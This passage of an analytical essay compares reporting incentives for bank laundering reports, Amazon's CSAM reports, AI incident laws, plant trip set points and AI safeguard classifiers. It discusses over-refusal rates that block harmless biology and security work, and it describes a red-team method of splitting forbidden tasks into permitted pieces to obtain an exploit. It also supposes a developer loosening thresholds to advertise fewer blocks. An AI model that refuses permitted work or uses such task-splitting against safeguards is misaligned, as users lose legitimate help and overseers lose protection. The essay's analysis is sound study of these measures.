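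Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 10,000 transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time:

| Signal | Laundering | Legal | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Low | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

The authority does best if the bank reports only the 1,080 transactions with a high signal. It can then investigate, say, 74% of those and only 1% of the rest. That makes about 890 investigations, which uncover 67 of the 100 cases.

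The bank has a different calculation to make. Once it has seen the signal, it saves money by reporting a transaction whenever:

**chance of laundering × chance that the authority finds out × fine > cost of a report**

For a transaction with a low signal, the two chances multiply to about one in 89,000. If a report costs $100, the bank will report even these transactions once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million. But if a check costs $1, the fine must be at least about $131,000 to make checking worthwhile.

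| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Cases uncovered by about 890 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing | 0 | 9 |
| $131,000 to $8.9 million | Reports high signals | 1,080 | 67 |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 9 |

When the bank reports everything, the authority chooses at random, as it would with no reports. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". The change is abrupt because the model has only two signals. Real suspicions vary in strength, so a bank would probably report weaker and weaker ones as the fine rose.

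A suitable fine does not always exist. Takáts shows that there is one only if:

**cost of a check ≤ (1 − *a*)(2*d* − 1) ÷ (1 − *d*) × cost of a report**

Here *a* is the share of transactions that are laundering and *d* is the accuracy of the signal. In the example, a check can cost at most 7.9 times as much as a report, a condition that a $1 check and a $100 report easily meet. But if software cut the cost of a report to 10 cents, any fine large enough to make the bank check its transactions would also make it report all of them.

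The model also implies that fines should be *lower* for more harmful crimes. The authority has more reason to investigate such crimes, including those in unreported transactions, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to be caught. If the authority investigated unreported transactions twice as often, the upper limit in the example would fall from $8.9 million to about $4.5 million.

### The American evidence and the remedies

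Takáts finds that American data fit the model. Fines and restitution payments for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999, while the estimated volume of laundering hardly changed. In 2005 the agency that receives the reports worried that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

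The agency's complaint is the most direct evidence, because prosecutions can fall for many reasons. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out any case where a bank's report helped to convict someone of a worse crime, such as drug trafficking.

Evidence from Italy is more favourable to pressure on banks. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authority followed it up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. These results are compatible with the model, since pressure can improve the reports of a bank that has been doing too little, and the model predicts harm only when the pressure becomes excessive.

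Takáts proposes lower fines and a period without fines for banks with a good reporting record. A third proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less informative. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so the industry would lose nothing overall. But a fee also makes justified reports more expensive, and a fee set too high would discourage reports the authority needs.

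### Amazon's million reports

American technology companies have a similar duty to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that passes the reports to the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports.

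Amazon used software to check images and videos from the public web against a database of known abuse material before training its models on them. The company told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything and that this produced many false positives (*Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data*, published in The Star, 2026).

In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers later found only 4,376 of 1,098,047 reports to be correct, or about one in 250. Amazon withdrew the rest.

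The case for a loose threshold is strong. The database contains images of real victims, and a model trained on such images might become better at producing new ones. The 4,376 confirmed items were serious finds, and a stricter threshold might have missed some.

The argument for a loose threshold applies mainly to *removing* doubtful items from the training data. Amazon scanned billions of items, so it lost little by discarding a million harmless ones. Reporting the same million to NCMEC left someone else to deal with the false alarms. Amazon could have kept the loose threshold for removal and had people check the matches before reporting them.

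NCMEC also complained about what the reports left out. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), investigators could act on none of the 1.1 million reports because they contained no information about a suspect or a location. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, that the reports did not include the file or its digital fingerprint. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

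Amazon said that it lacked the necessary details because of how it obtained the data. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* adds that the company had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable, and had sent them through a separate channel. This probably limited the damage, because investigators could set the whole group aside without neglecting Amazon's other reports, although they would also have set aside the 4,376 correct ones. Amazon later supplied web addresses for confirmed items where it had them.

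Lawfare describes an officer who needs 15 minutes to close a low-priority report. At that rate, investigators would have needed about 273,000 hours to close all the false reports, equal to more than 130 people working full time for a year. They probably spent far less time, because officers are unlikely to have opened each one. Still, NCMEC has to find the urgent cases among all the reports it receives. In 2025, it received 21.3 million reports of all kinds and identified more than 53,000 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

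### Whether fear of a fine explains the reports

Under the U.S. Code, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report abuse material can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law does not require companies to search for it. It also did not require Amazon to say where the items came from, so a company can comply with a report that is nearly useless.

Like the bank, Amazon can be penalized for failing to report but not for reporting too much, and its software makes each report take little effort. But the $850,000 penalty is small for Amazon and applies only to deliberate failures. The company probably had more to fear from being found to have trained a model on images of abused children. Amazon gives caution as its reason and does not mention fines.

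Other companies may have over-reported partly for publicity. NCMEC wrote to the Senate that many of them "regularly tout" their number of reports without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Amazon's 2025 transparency report instead begins with 26,500 confirmed reports from all its businesses, then gives the 1,120,171 it originally filed.

The large number misled people anyway. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, citing 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of the year. Pfefferkorn points out that 380,000 of these came from Amazon, which says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons.

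Later figures from NCMEC cast doubt on Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. Even excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 about offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material, well above the 67,000 AI-related reports of every kind in 2024. Better detection could explain part of the rise.

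Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into Amazon and seven other companies in April 2026. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon had people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports included the source address and the file. The inquiry worked somewhat like Takáts's fee, by penalizing companies for useless reports, but it did not penalize good reports as a fee on every report would.

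### What AI incident laws punish

Laws that require AI developers to report incidents could create the same problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 15 days of discovering it. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

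The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

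Both laws penalize developers for failing to report an incident, but not for making an honest report that turns out to be unnecessary. They also prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that invented an incident could be penalized.

Blocked requests are almost entirely outside both laws. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI legislation, defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York uses the same definition:

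- death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or alters or steals them
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a weapon or a cyberattack
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

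The first three require actual harm. If a user asks for help with a nerve agent and the model refuses, the developer has nothing to report, however often this happens. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not require companies to report even a specific and substantial danger to the public.

The fourth kind requires no harm, so it might cover a model that tried to deceive its monitor and was stopped. The definition excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the developer has to judge whether the risk was "materially" higher. A developer that wanted a low count could argue that the increase was not material, much as an engineer can argue that a trip protected only equipment.

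The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty, but with little practical effect so far. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to notify the authorities of serious incidents. The trigger is again harm, such as a death or a serious breach of fundamental rights, so a successful block would not normally count. Member states largely decide the penalties for failing to report, and Article 73 contains none for over-reporting.

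A July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, so the duty probably applies to almost nothing until then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

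None of these laws seems likely to produce a flood of reports like Amazon's at present. The American definitions are much narrower than "suspicious", and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, which both states define as more than $500 million. New York's 72-hour limit may lead an unsure developer to report just in case, but so few events qualify that officials could still read every report.

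That could change if legislators extended the duty to blocked attempts in order to get earlier warnings. A developer could have software report every block at almost no cost, like the bank whose reports cost 10 cents each. Under the same penalties, the developer would have little reason to leave any out.

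## How moving a threshold changes the count

A developer that had to report every blocked request could still influence the total by changing how suspicious a request must look before the software blocks it. Process plants have a similar choice, and its effect is easier to see because their threshold is a pressure or temperature.

### A trip at 4 bar or at 5 bar

A trip's *set point* is the value at which it acts. API fixes the limits on release mass for every company, but a plant's own engineers choose its set points. If they raise a pressure set point, the plant has fewer trips even though the pressure behaves as before.

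Suppose a vessel has 200 pressure excursions a year. If nothing stopped them, they would peak at an average of 2 bar above normal. The peaks follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are common and large ones are rare. With the set point in bar above normal, and *e* equal to about 2.718, the expected number of trips is:

**trips per year = 200 × e^(−set point ÷ 2)**

Raising the trip set point from 4 to 5 bar above normal cuts the number of trips from about 27 a year to about 16, a 39% reduction. If the number of excursions rose by half in the same year, to 300, the plant would have about 25 trips at the new set point, still fewer than the original 27 even though pressure control had become much worse.

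The threshold can also move without anyone deciding to move it. If the trip's sensor drifts until it reads 0.2 bar too low, the plant will have about 10% fewer trips.

### When a higher set point is sound

Suppose the vessel's relief valve opens at 6 bar above normal. Without a trip, about ten excursions a year would reach that pressure. The other trips stop the plant for excursions that would have peaked below it without a trip. Suppose also that the pressure rises by 0.1 bar per second in a fast excursion.

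| Trip set point | Trips a year | Trips that were not needed to keep the relief valve shut | Time from set point to relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bar | 45 | 35 | 30 seconds |
| 4 bar | 27 | 17 | 20 seconds |
| 5 bar | 16 | 6 | 10 seconds |

Raising the set point from 4 to 5 bar avoids about 11 unnecessary trips. This is a gain because shutdowns interrupt production and people make mistakes during restarts, but only if a trip at 5 bar can still stop the ten dangerous excursions in time.

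A briefing note from InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, gives the rule that the sensor, logic and valve must together respond within the time the process allows, minus an allowance for error in the trip setting. They must still do so at the end of their working life, because equipment can slow with age.

If the trip in the example takes 8 seconds when new and slows by 0.4 seconds a year, it will take 10 seconds after five years. With a set point of 5 bar, a fast excursion could then reach the relief valve before the trip finishes. With a set point of 4 bar, this could not happen until the trip was 30 years old.

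Raising the set point is therefore sound engineering if the engineers have checked the response time and will repair or replace the valve before it becomes too slow. If they raise it because the unit trips too often and never check the response time, they use up safety margin. The trip count falls from 27 to 16 in either case. The relief valve might eventually reveal the mistake by lifting more often, but by then the vessel would have lost a layer of protection.

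Even a careful increase in the set point leaves less time for the trip to work. If a new kind of fault made the pressure rise twice as fast, there would be 10 seconds for it to work with the lower set point and 5 with the higher one.

### Time delays

Engineers can also leave the set point alone and delay the trip. Gould (2025), in *Revamps 2025 Issue*, describes this design for a refinery's steam system, which normally runs at 230°C. When the steam reaches 280°C, a timer starts, giving the control system time to cool the steam by spraying in more water. If the steam is still too hot when the timer runs out, the system shuts down. The design also includes a trip with a higher set point.

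Gould used a computer simulation to show that the delay could avoid an unnecessary shutdown while leaving the safety system enough time to act. Simulation is a good way to check the timing, but it doesn't show how many trips the delay would prevent in practice.

In the pressure example, suppose excursions that pass 4 bar stay above it for 20 seconds on average, again exponentially distributed. A 10-second delay would then reduce the trips from 27 to 16, as raising the set point by 1 bar did. The delay would also use up the same 10 seconds in a fast excursion. Someone who checked only whether the set point had changed would miss the delay.

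### Two out of three sensors

A trip with one sensor acts whenever that sensor reads too high, even if it is faulty. Many plants therefore install several sensors and require a certain number to agree, which engineers call *voting*. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains that the choice of voting scheme depends on how the equipment can fail, how much safety the plant needs and what a false trip would cost.

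For a comparison with invented figures, suppose each sensor gives a false high reading once in ten years and staff repair it within three days. Each sensor also has a 1% chance of not responding to a genuine high pressure. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

| Sensors that must read high | False trips a year | Chance of missing a genuine high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.1 | 1% |
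| Either of two | 0.2 | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.0002 | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.0005 | 0.03% |

A manager who looked only at the number of trips would require two sensors to agree, which is the worst of these arrangements at detecting real danger. Requiring two out of three gives nearly as few false trips and misses far fewer real dangers. PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) recommends it because it addresses both false trips and missed dangers. The sensors may share a fault, such as a calibration error, so the real figures for any arrangement with several sensors would be worse.

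If a site with 20 such trips changed from "either of two" to "two of three", its false trips would fall from four a year to about one a century. CCPS would exclude false trips from the count anyway, but staff cannot always tell which trips are false.

Voting also slightly changes the effective set point, because sensors never agree perfectly. An "either of two" trip acts when the higher reading reaches the set point, but a "two of three" trip acts only when the middle reading does, so the pressure usually has to rise a little further.

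### From pressure to suspicion

Many AI safeguards use a *classifier*, a program that scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. The safeguard blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests and answers, but also more harmless ones.

The number of blocks depends on three rates. The *base rate* is the share of all requests that are harmful. The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful requests that the safeguard blocks, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Together they give:

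**blocks = requests × [base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]**

Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The following table uses invented rates for three thresholds. *Precision* is the share of blocked requests that were harmful.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Blocks | Harmful requests missed | Precision |
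|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 1% | about 1,000,940 | 50 | 0.09% (1 in 1,054) |
| Medium | 85% | 0.1% | about 100,850 | 150 | 0.8% (1 in 119) |
| Loose | 60% | 0.01% | about 10,600 | 400 | 5.7% (1 in 18) |

On the same traffic, the strict threshold produces 94 times as many blocks as the loose one and one-eighth as many misses. Moving from loose to medium adds about 360 blocks for each additional harmful request caught, and moving from medium to strict adds about 9,000. That many blocks may be worthwhile to stop a request for help with a biological weapon, but hardly to stop one for help with a rude email.

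When harmful requests are this rare, the number of blocks is roughly the number of requests multiplied by the false positive rate, so it contains little information about misuse. If the number of harmful requests doubled to 2,000, the strict setting would produce about 940 more blocks, an increase of 0.09%. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 1.001% would add slightly more.

More blocks mean fewer misses in this table because it shows one classifier at three thresholds. The pattern does not hold across different classifiers. One with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.05% would block about 51,000 requests and miss 30, outperforming the strict setting with a twentieth of the blocks. A poor one with rates of 30% and 1% would block about 1,000,290 requests, almost the same total as the strict setting, and miss 700. A reader who saw only the total blocks could not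 tell which classifier was safer.

### Refusal rates for successive classifiers

Anthropic trains its *constitutional classifiers* on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, mainly to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation reduced the success rate of *jailbreaks* (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate was 0.38% for the first generation and 0.05% for the second, which would mean 380,000 and 50,000 refusals per 100 million requests.

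Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The underlying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the share of *all* queries refused. If harmful requests were as rare as in the table, they could make up at most 2% of the refusals, so the difference would be small. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

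Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a serious vulnerability when an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
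| Reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Adds a cheap first screening | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The version that refused the most was the easiest to break, but the hardest to break was not the one that refused the least. These are the best published figures for the claim that a refusal rate does not identify the safer system. But the order of the last three is uncertain, because one more vulnerability in the final version would have put it behind the two above it. The versions also guarded different models, and the payments to the attackers changed between rounds.

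The table also shows that the older design refused only 0.073% in the paper's own tests. Much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore probably came from a different threshold, different traffic or other changes in the setup rather than the new design.

To compare the designs fairly, the researchers set thresholds for the older one and the version that reads requests and answers together so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Choosing a threshold to produce a particular number is justified here because if two classifiers refuse the same share of the same conversations, the one that misses fewer attacks is better.

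### The same threshold with different traffic

A classifier's false positive rate depends on what people ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, reports a rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder test. If 100,000 more of the 100 million requests resembled the GPQA questions, the developer would record about 26,000 more blocks with the same threshold and no more misuse.

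Models can also refuse very different amounts of harmless material while catching about the same amount of dangerous material. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on the genetic or protein sequences of toxins and on harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, and the difference between the two models on toxins could be due to chance. In a batch of 1,000 sequences with ten toxins, these rates would give about 380 refusals for Sonnet 5 and 73 for Opus 4.8, and each model would catch about eight of the toxins.

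Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only one sequence, a harmless one, on the ground that it contained invalid codes. Its false positive rate was therefore close to zero, but its safeguards would have stopped none of the toxins.

A true positive rate is harder to measure in real traffic, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful requests. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 assessed each conversation after responding. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both missed does not lower them.

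A false positive rate of 1% would be a serious problem for a safeguard that blocks requests, as the strict setting shows. It is easier to accept here because the assessment does not interrupt the user, and reviewers can use its priority score to start with the most serious cases.

### How Claude Fable 5's safeguards changed

Fable 5's classifier thresholds changed several times within three months. When a classifier triggers, a less capable model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*. At launch on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

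That figure covers every trigger, including justified ones, and counts sessions rather than requests. If each session had 20 requests, and each request had the same independent chance of a trigger, 5% of sessions would correspond to only 0.26% of requests. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief nevertheless treated the figure as a false positive rate of about 5%, and said that legitimate security work triggered the safeguards much more often.

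The low average and the practitioner's complaint can both be accurate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one group of testers saw fallbacks on about 8% of a mixed set of tasks, while another saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A security team would send the model far more cybersecurity questions than an average user would.

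The first major change made the safeguards stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It also says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the new classifier increased the number of blocks but did little to reduce danger, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

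Later changes went the other way. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic had deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, and it now made that margin smaller. This is like raising a trip's set point closer to the dangerous level, but Anthropic also improved the classifier, so the change did not necessarily reduce protection.

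Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful research and for dual-use research, which could help or harm people, but it gives no miss rate. Without one, readers can't tell whether an 85% fall in fallbacks came from a better classifier that misses less or from a looser one that misses more.

A published reduction in cybersecurity interventions can also come from permitting something that was previously forbidden. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 could now search source code for vulnerabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that triggers fell from 42% to 5% on one benchmark, where the safeguards of OpenAI's Sol model never triggered. Sol's safeguards could be more precise or more permissive, and the trigger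 rate is not enough to tell which.

Fable 5.1, released in September, also allows these searches. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. It presents the change partly as a response to customer feedback. Anthropic does not say how much of the reduction comes from the new permission and how much from fewer mistakes.

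There is at least some evidence about the other error, failing to block harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers reached the top of the scale on a test of harmful cyber requests. Fable 5.1 also resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable than Opus 5, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it, so Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless defensive coding.

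A perfect score on a set of known harmful requests does not rule out misses on other requests. Testers from Trajectory Labs split forbidden tasks into pieces that were each permitted. In four sessions they eventually obtained a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Lowering the threshold for individual requests would be a poor remedy because each piece looked like ordinary work.

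### Tuning for the number

When engineers tune a safeguard for safety or usability, they weigh the cases it might miss against the false alarms it might raise. Someone tuning it for the count chooses the threshold for its effect on a figure that others will judge. Both approaches can lead to the same setting. The plant manager in the earlier bonus example might have an excellent engineering case for raising the set point from 4 to 5 bar, but if the bonus were $2,000 for each trip avoided, the change would also bring the manager about $21,000 a year.

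There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer moving a threshold to improve a published count. Anthropic said it changed Fable 5 because of the danger of misuse, the government's concerns and complaints from users. A company that wanted to advertise a large number of blocked requests would also have had little reason to cut them by 60% or 85%. But outsiders rarely see the thresholds or the discussions behind them, so this is weak evidence that developers never adjust thresholds to change the count.

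Developers of these safeguards may be more tempted to lower the count than to raise it, because a low rate reassures customers. In the worked example, a developer that moved from the medium threshold to the loose one could truthfully announce 89% fewer blocks. The safeguard would also miss 250 more harmful requests, and customers would be unlikely to notice unless someone tested it with requests known to be harmful.

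## How changing definitions change the count

Parts of a definition other than the threshold can change too. *Definitional drift* is a change over time in what people count under an unchanged name. A committee may revise the definition, people may gradually apply it differently, or an organisation may switch to another unit. A committee's revision is the easiest to allow for, because it has a date and usually comes with reasons.

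### What API changed in 2016 and 2021

The first edition of API's RP 754, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), said that work on a revision would begin after two full years of data collection. New editions followed in 2016, 2021 and 2026. A company's ten-year plot of Tier 1 events therefore combines counts made under at least two definitions.

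Kelly Keim, an ExxonMobil engineer and vice-chair of the drafting committee, explained the 2016 changes in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017). API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) replaced a guide of the same name written for the 2016 edition, and comparing the two shows the 2021 changes. The examples below assume that nobody was hurt or evacuated, and that only the first event involved a fire.

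| Event | Old tier | New tier | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire with $60,000 of damage | 1 | 2 | 2016 |
| 100 kg of natural gas released indoors | 2 | 1 | 2016 |
| 500 kg of nitrogen released outdoors | Neither | 2 | 2016 |
| 2,500 kg of strong acid released outdoors | 1 | 2 | 2021 |
| 500 kg of strong acid released outdoors | 2 | Neither | 2021 |
| 1,500 kg of moderately strong acid released outdoors | 2 | Neither | 2021 |

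In 2016 the committee raised the minimum damage for a Tier 1 fire from $25,000 to $100,000, because it wanted these fires to be about as serious as other Tier 1 events. The lower limit for Tier 2 stayed at $2,500, so the two tiers together still covered the same fires. A company could report fewer Tier 1 fires without having had fewer fires, but adding the two tiers would have shown that the total had not fallen.

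Other changes in 2016 made the count larger. The committee cut the indoor Tier 1 limits from 50% of the outdoor limits to 10%, because computer modelling of how gas spreads had shown that a tenth of the outdoor quantity could do similar harm indoors, even with good ventilation. It also added gases such as nitrogen, because a large release can displace the air and suffocate people.

The 2021 edition downgraded corrosive materials. Before, 2,000 kg of a strong acid released outdoors was a Tier 1 event and 200 kg was a Tier 2 event. Now no quantity is enough for Tier 1, and Tier 2 starts at 1,000 kg. Moderately strong acids no longer count by quantity, although a release still counts if it injures someone. CCPS, which revised its own guide together with API, says the reason was that corrosive releases had tended to do less harm than toxic or flammable ones.

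CCPS acknowledges that the change may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of acid released. It does not estimate by how much, and the effect would differ between companies. Suppose two companies each report 20 Tier 1 events, and four of the first company's events were outdoor acid spills that counted only because of their size. The first company's total would fall to 16, while the second, which handles no acid, would still report 20.

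The companies that report these figures belong to the industry that writes the definitions, so they have an interest in a lower count. That interest does not easily explain the 2016 changes, since some of them added events. The case for downgrading acids is also plausible, but CCPS gives no figures on the harm done by acid spills, so readers have to take the comparison on trust.

Smaller changes in wording can also remove events. The 2016 guide classified a drainage system as secondary containment, meaning a barrier that catches material after it has escaped. The 2022 guide classifies a closed drainage system as part of primary containment, so liquid that leaks from a pipe into a closed drain no longer counts as a loss of containment. CCPS expects that clarifications like this one could lower the count.

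Some events that no longer count as Tier 2 may be counted in Tier 3 instead, because CCPS treats a significant release below the Tier 2 limit as a near miss. A plant that followed this definition could have reported fewer Tier 2 events and more near misses after 2021 with no change in its operations. A manager might then have attributed the increase in near misses to staff being more willing to report them.

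### Relief device discharges and fires

In both the 2016 and 2021 editions, a large discharge from a relief device counts as Tier 1 or 2 only if it has one of four listed consequences. But the 2016 guide also had a general criterion for any "release of material" above the limit, with no exception for relief devices. Someone who read it literally could have counted a large discharge that had none of the four consequences. The 2022 guide explicitly excludes such discharges. The 2016 guide was probably never meant to include them, so the new wording may have changed the totals only at companies that had misunderstood the old wording.

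The definition of one of the four consequences, a discharge to a potentially unsafe location, became wider in one respect and narrower in another. The older guide refers to a hazard to personnel "due to their proximity". The newer one covers a hazard to personnel "whether present or not", but excludes places where the company controls access.

The 2021 edition also limited the general criterion to *unignited* releases. This is why CCPS could assign Tier 2 to an 800 kg release that caught fire and did $3,500 of damage. Under the literal 2016 wording, its mass alone would have put it in Tier 1. According to API, the 2026 edition again refines how companies assess fires and unignited releases, so this part of the count may shift.

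The 2026 edition also raises the cost limits to account for inflation, because rising prices can change the count even when the definition stays the same. If repair costs rise by half, a fire that once did $1,800 of damage now does $2,700 and enters Tier 2, although the fire is no worse. Raising the limit in line with costs restores the count's original meaning. The fourfold increase in 2016 did more than that, since it far exceeded six years of inflation.

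### When people widen a category

People can also change what they count while the written definition stays the same. The psychologists David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed one way this happens in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (*Science*, 2018).

Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the other, that share fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

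People widened the category of blue as blue dots became rarer, even when they were warned about the effect or paid to be consistent. They narrowed the category when blue dots became more common. The widening also occurred when people looked for threatening expressions in 800 computer-generated faces and for unethical studies among 240 research proposals.

If staff class a larger share of demands as countable when demands fall, and a smaller share when demands rise, the recorded count will change less than the demands do. Suppose demands halve from 100 to 50 a year, while the share classed as countable rises from 60% to 80%. The count falls by only a third, from 60 to 40. If demands instead double to 200 and the share falls to 40%, the count rises by only a third, from 60 to 80.

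The experiments took place over a short session, and the participants had no bonus or reputation that depended on the total. The change also mainly affected ambiguous cases. An engineer is unlikely to start seeing trips that never happened, but might start to regard a borderline trip as protecting people when few clear examples are left.

### When people get used to an anomaly

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a change in the opposite direction, which she calls the *normalization of deviance*. The book is about the booster seals that had been damaged on several flights before the space shuttle Challenger exploded.

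The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals by hot gas. When engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they treated it as an anomaly and investigated. Their tests and calculations indicated that a seal could lose much more material and still work, so they judged the risk acceptable. Damage on later flights seemed to fit what they already knew, and when it went beyond their experience, they widened the range they accepted. Vaughan argues that they were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not believe they were gambling with lives.

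NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the seal's radius. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this reasoning. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, so he argued that the erosion was evidence of a problem and that NASA could not use it to measure how safe the seals were.

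The engineers kept recording the damage. A count of eroded seals would have risen, but a count of erosion judged unacceptable could have stayed near zero. Staff at the refinery that left out trips because the safeguards had worked made a similar judgement, although it is not known whether they reached it gradually.

When demands become more frequent, normalization and the effect in Levari and colleagues' experiments can both lower the share of demands that people record. When demands become rarer, the effect in the experiments would raise that share, and people would have fewer repetitions to get used to. If demands stay at the same level for years without an accident, only normalization would be expected to lower the count.

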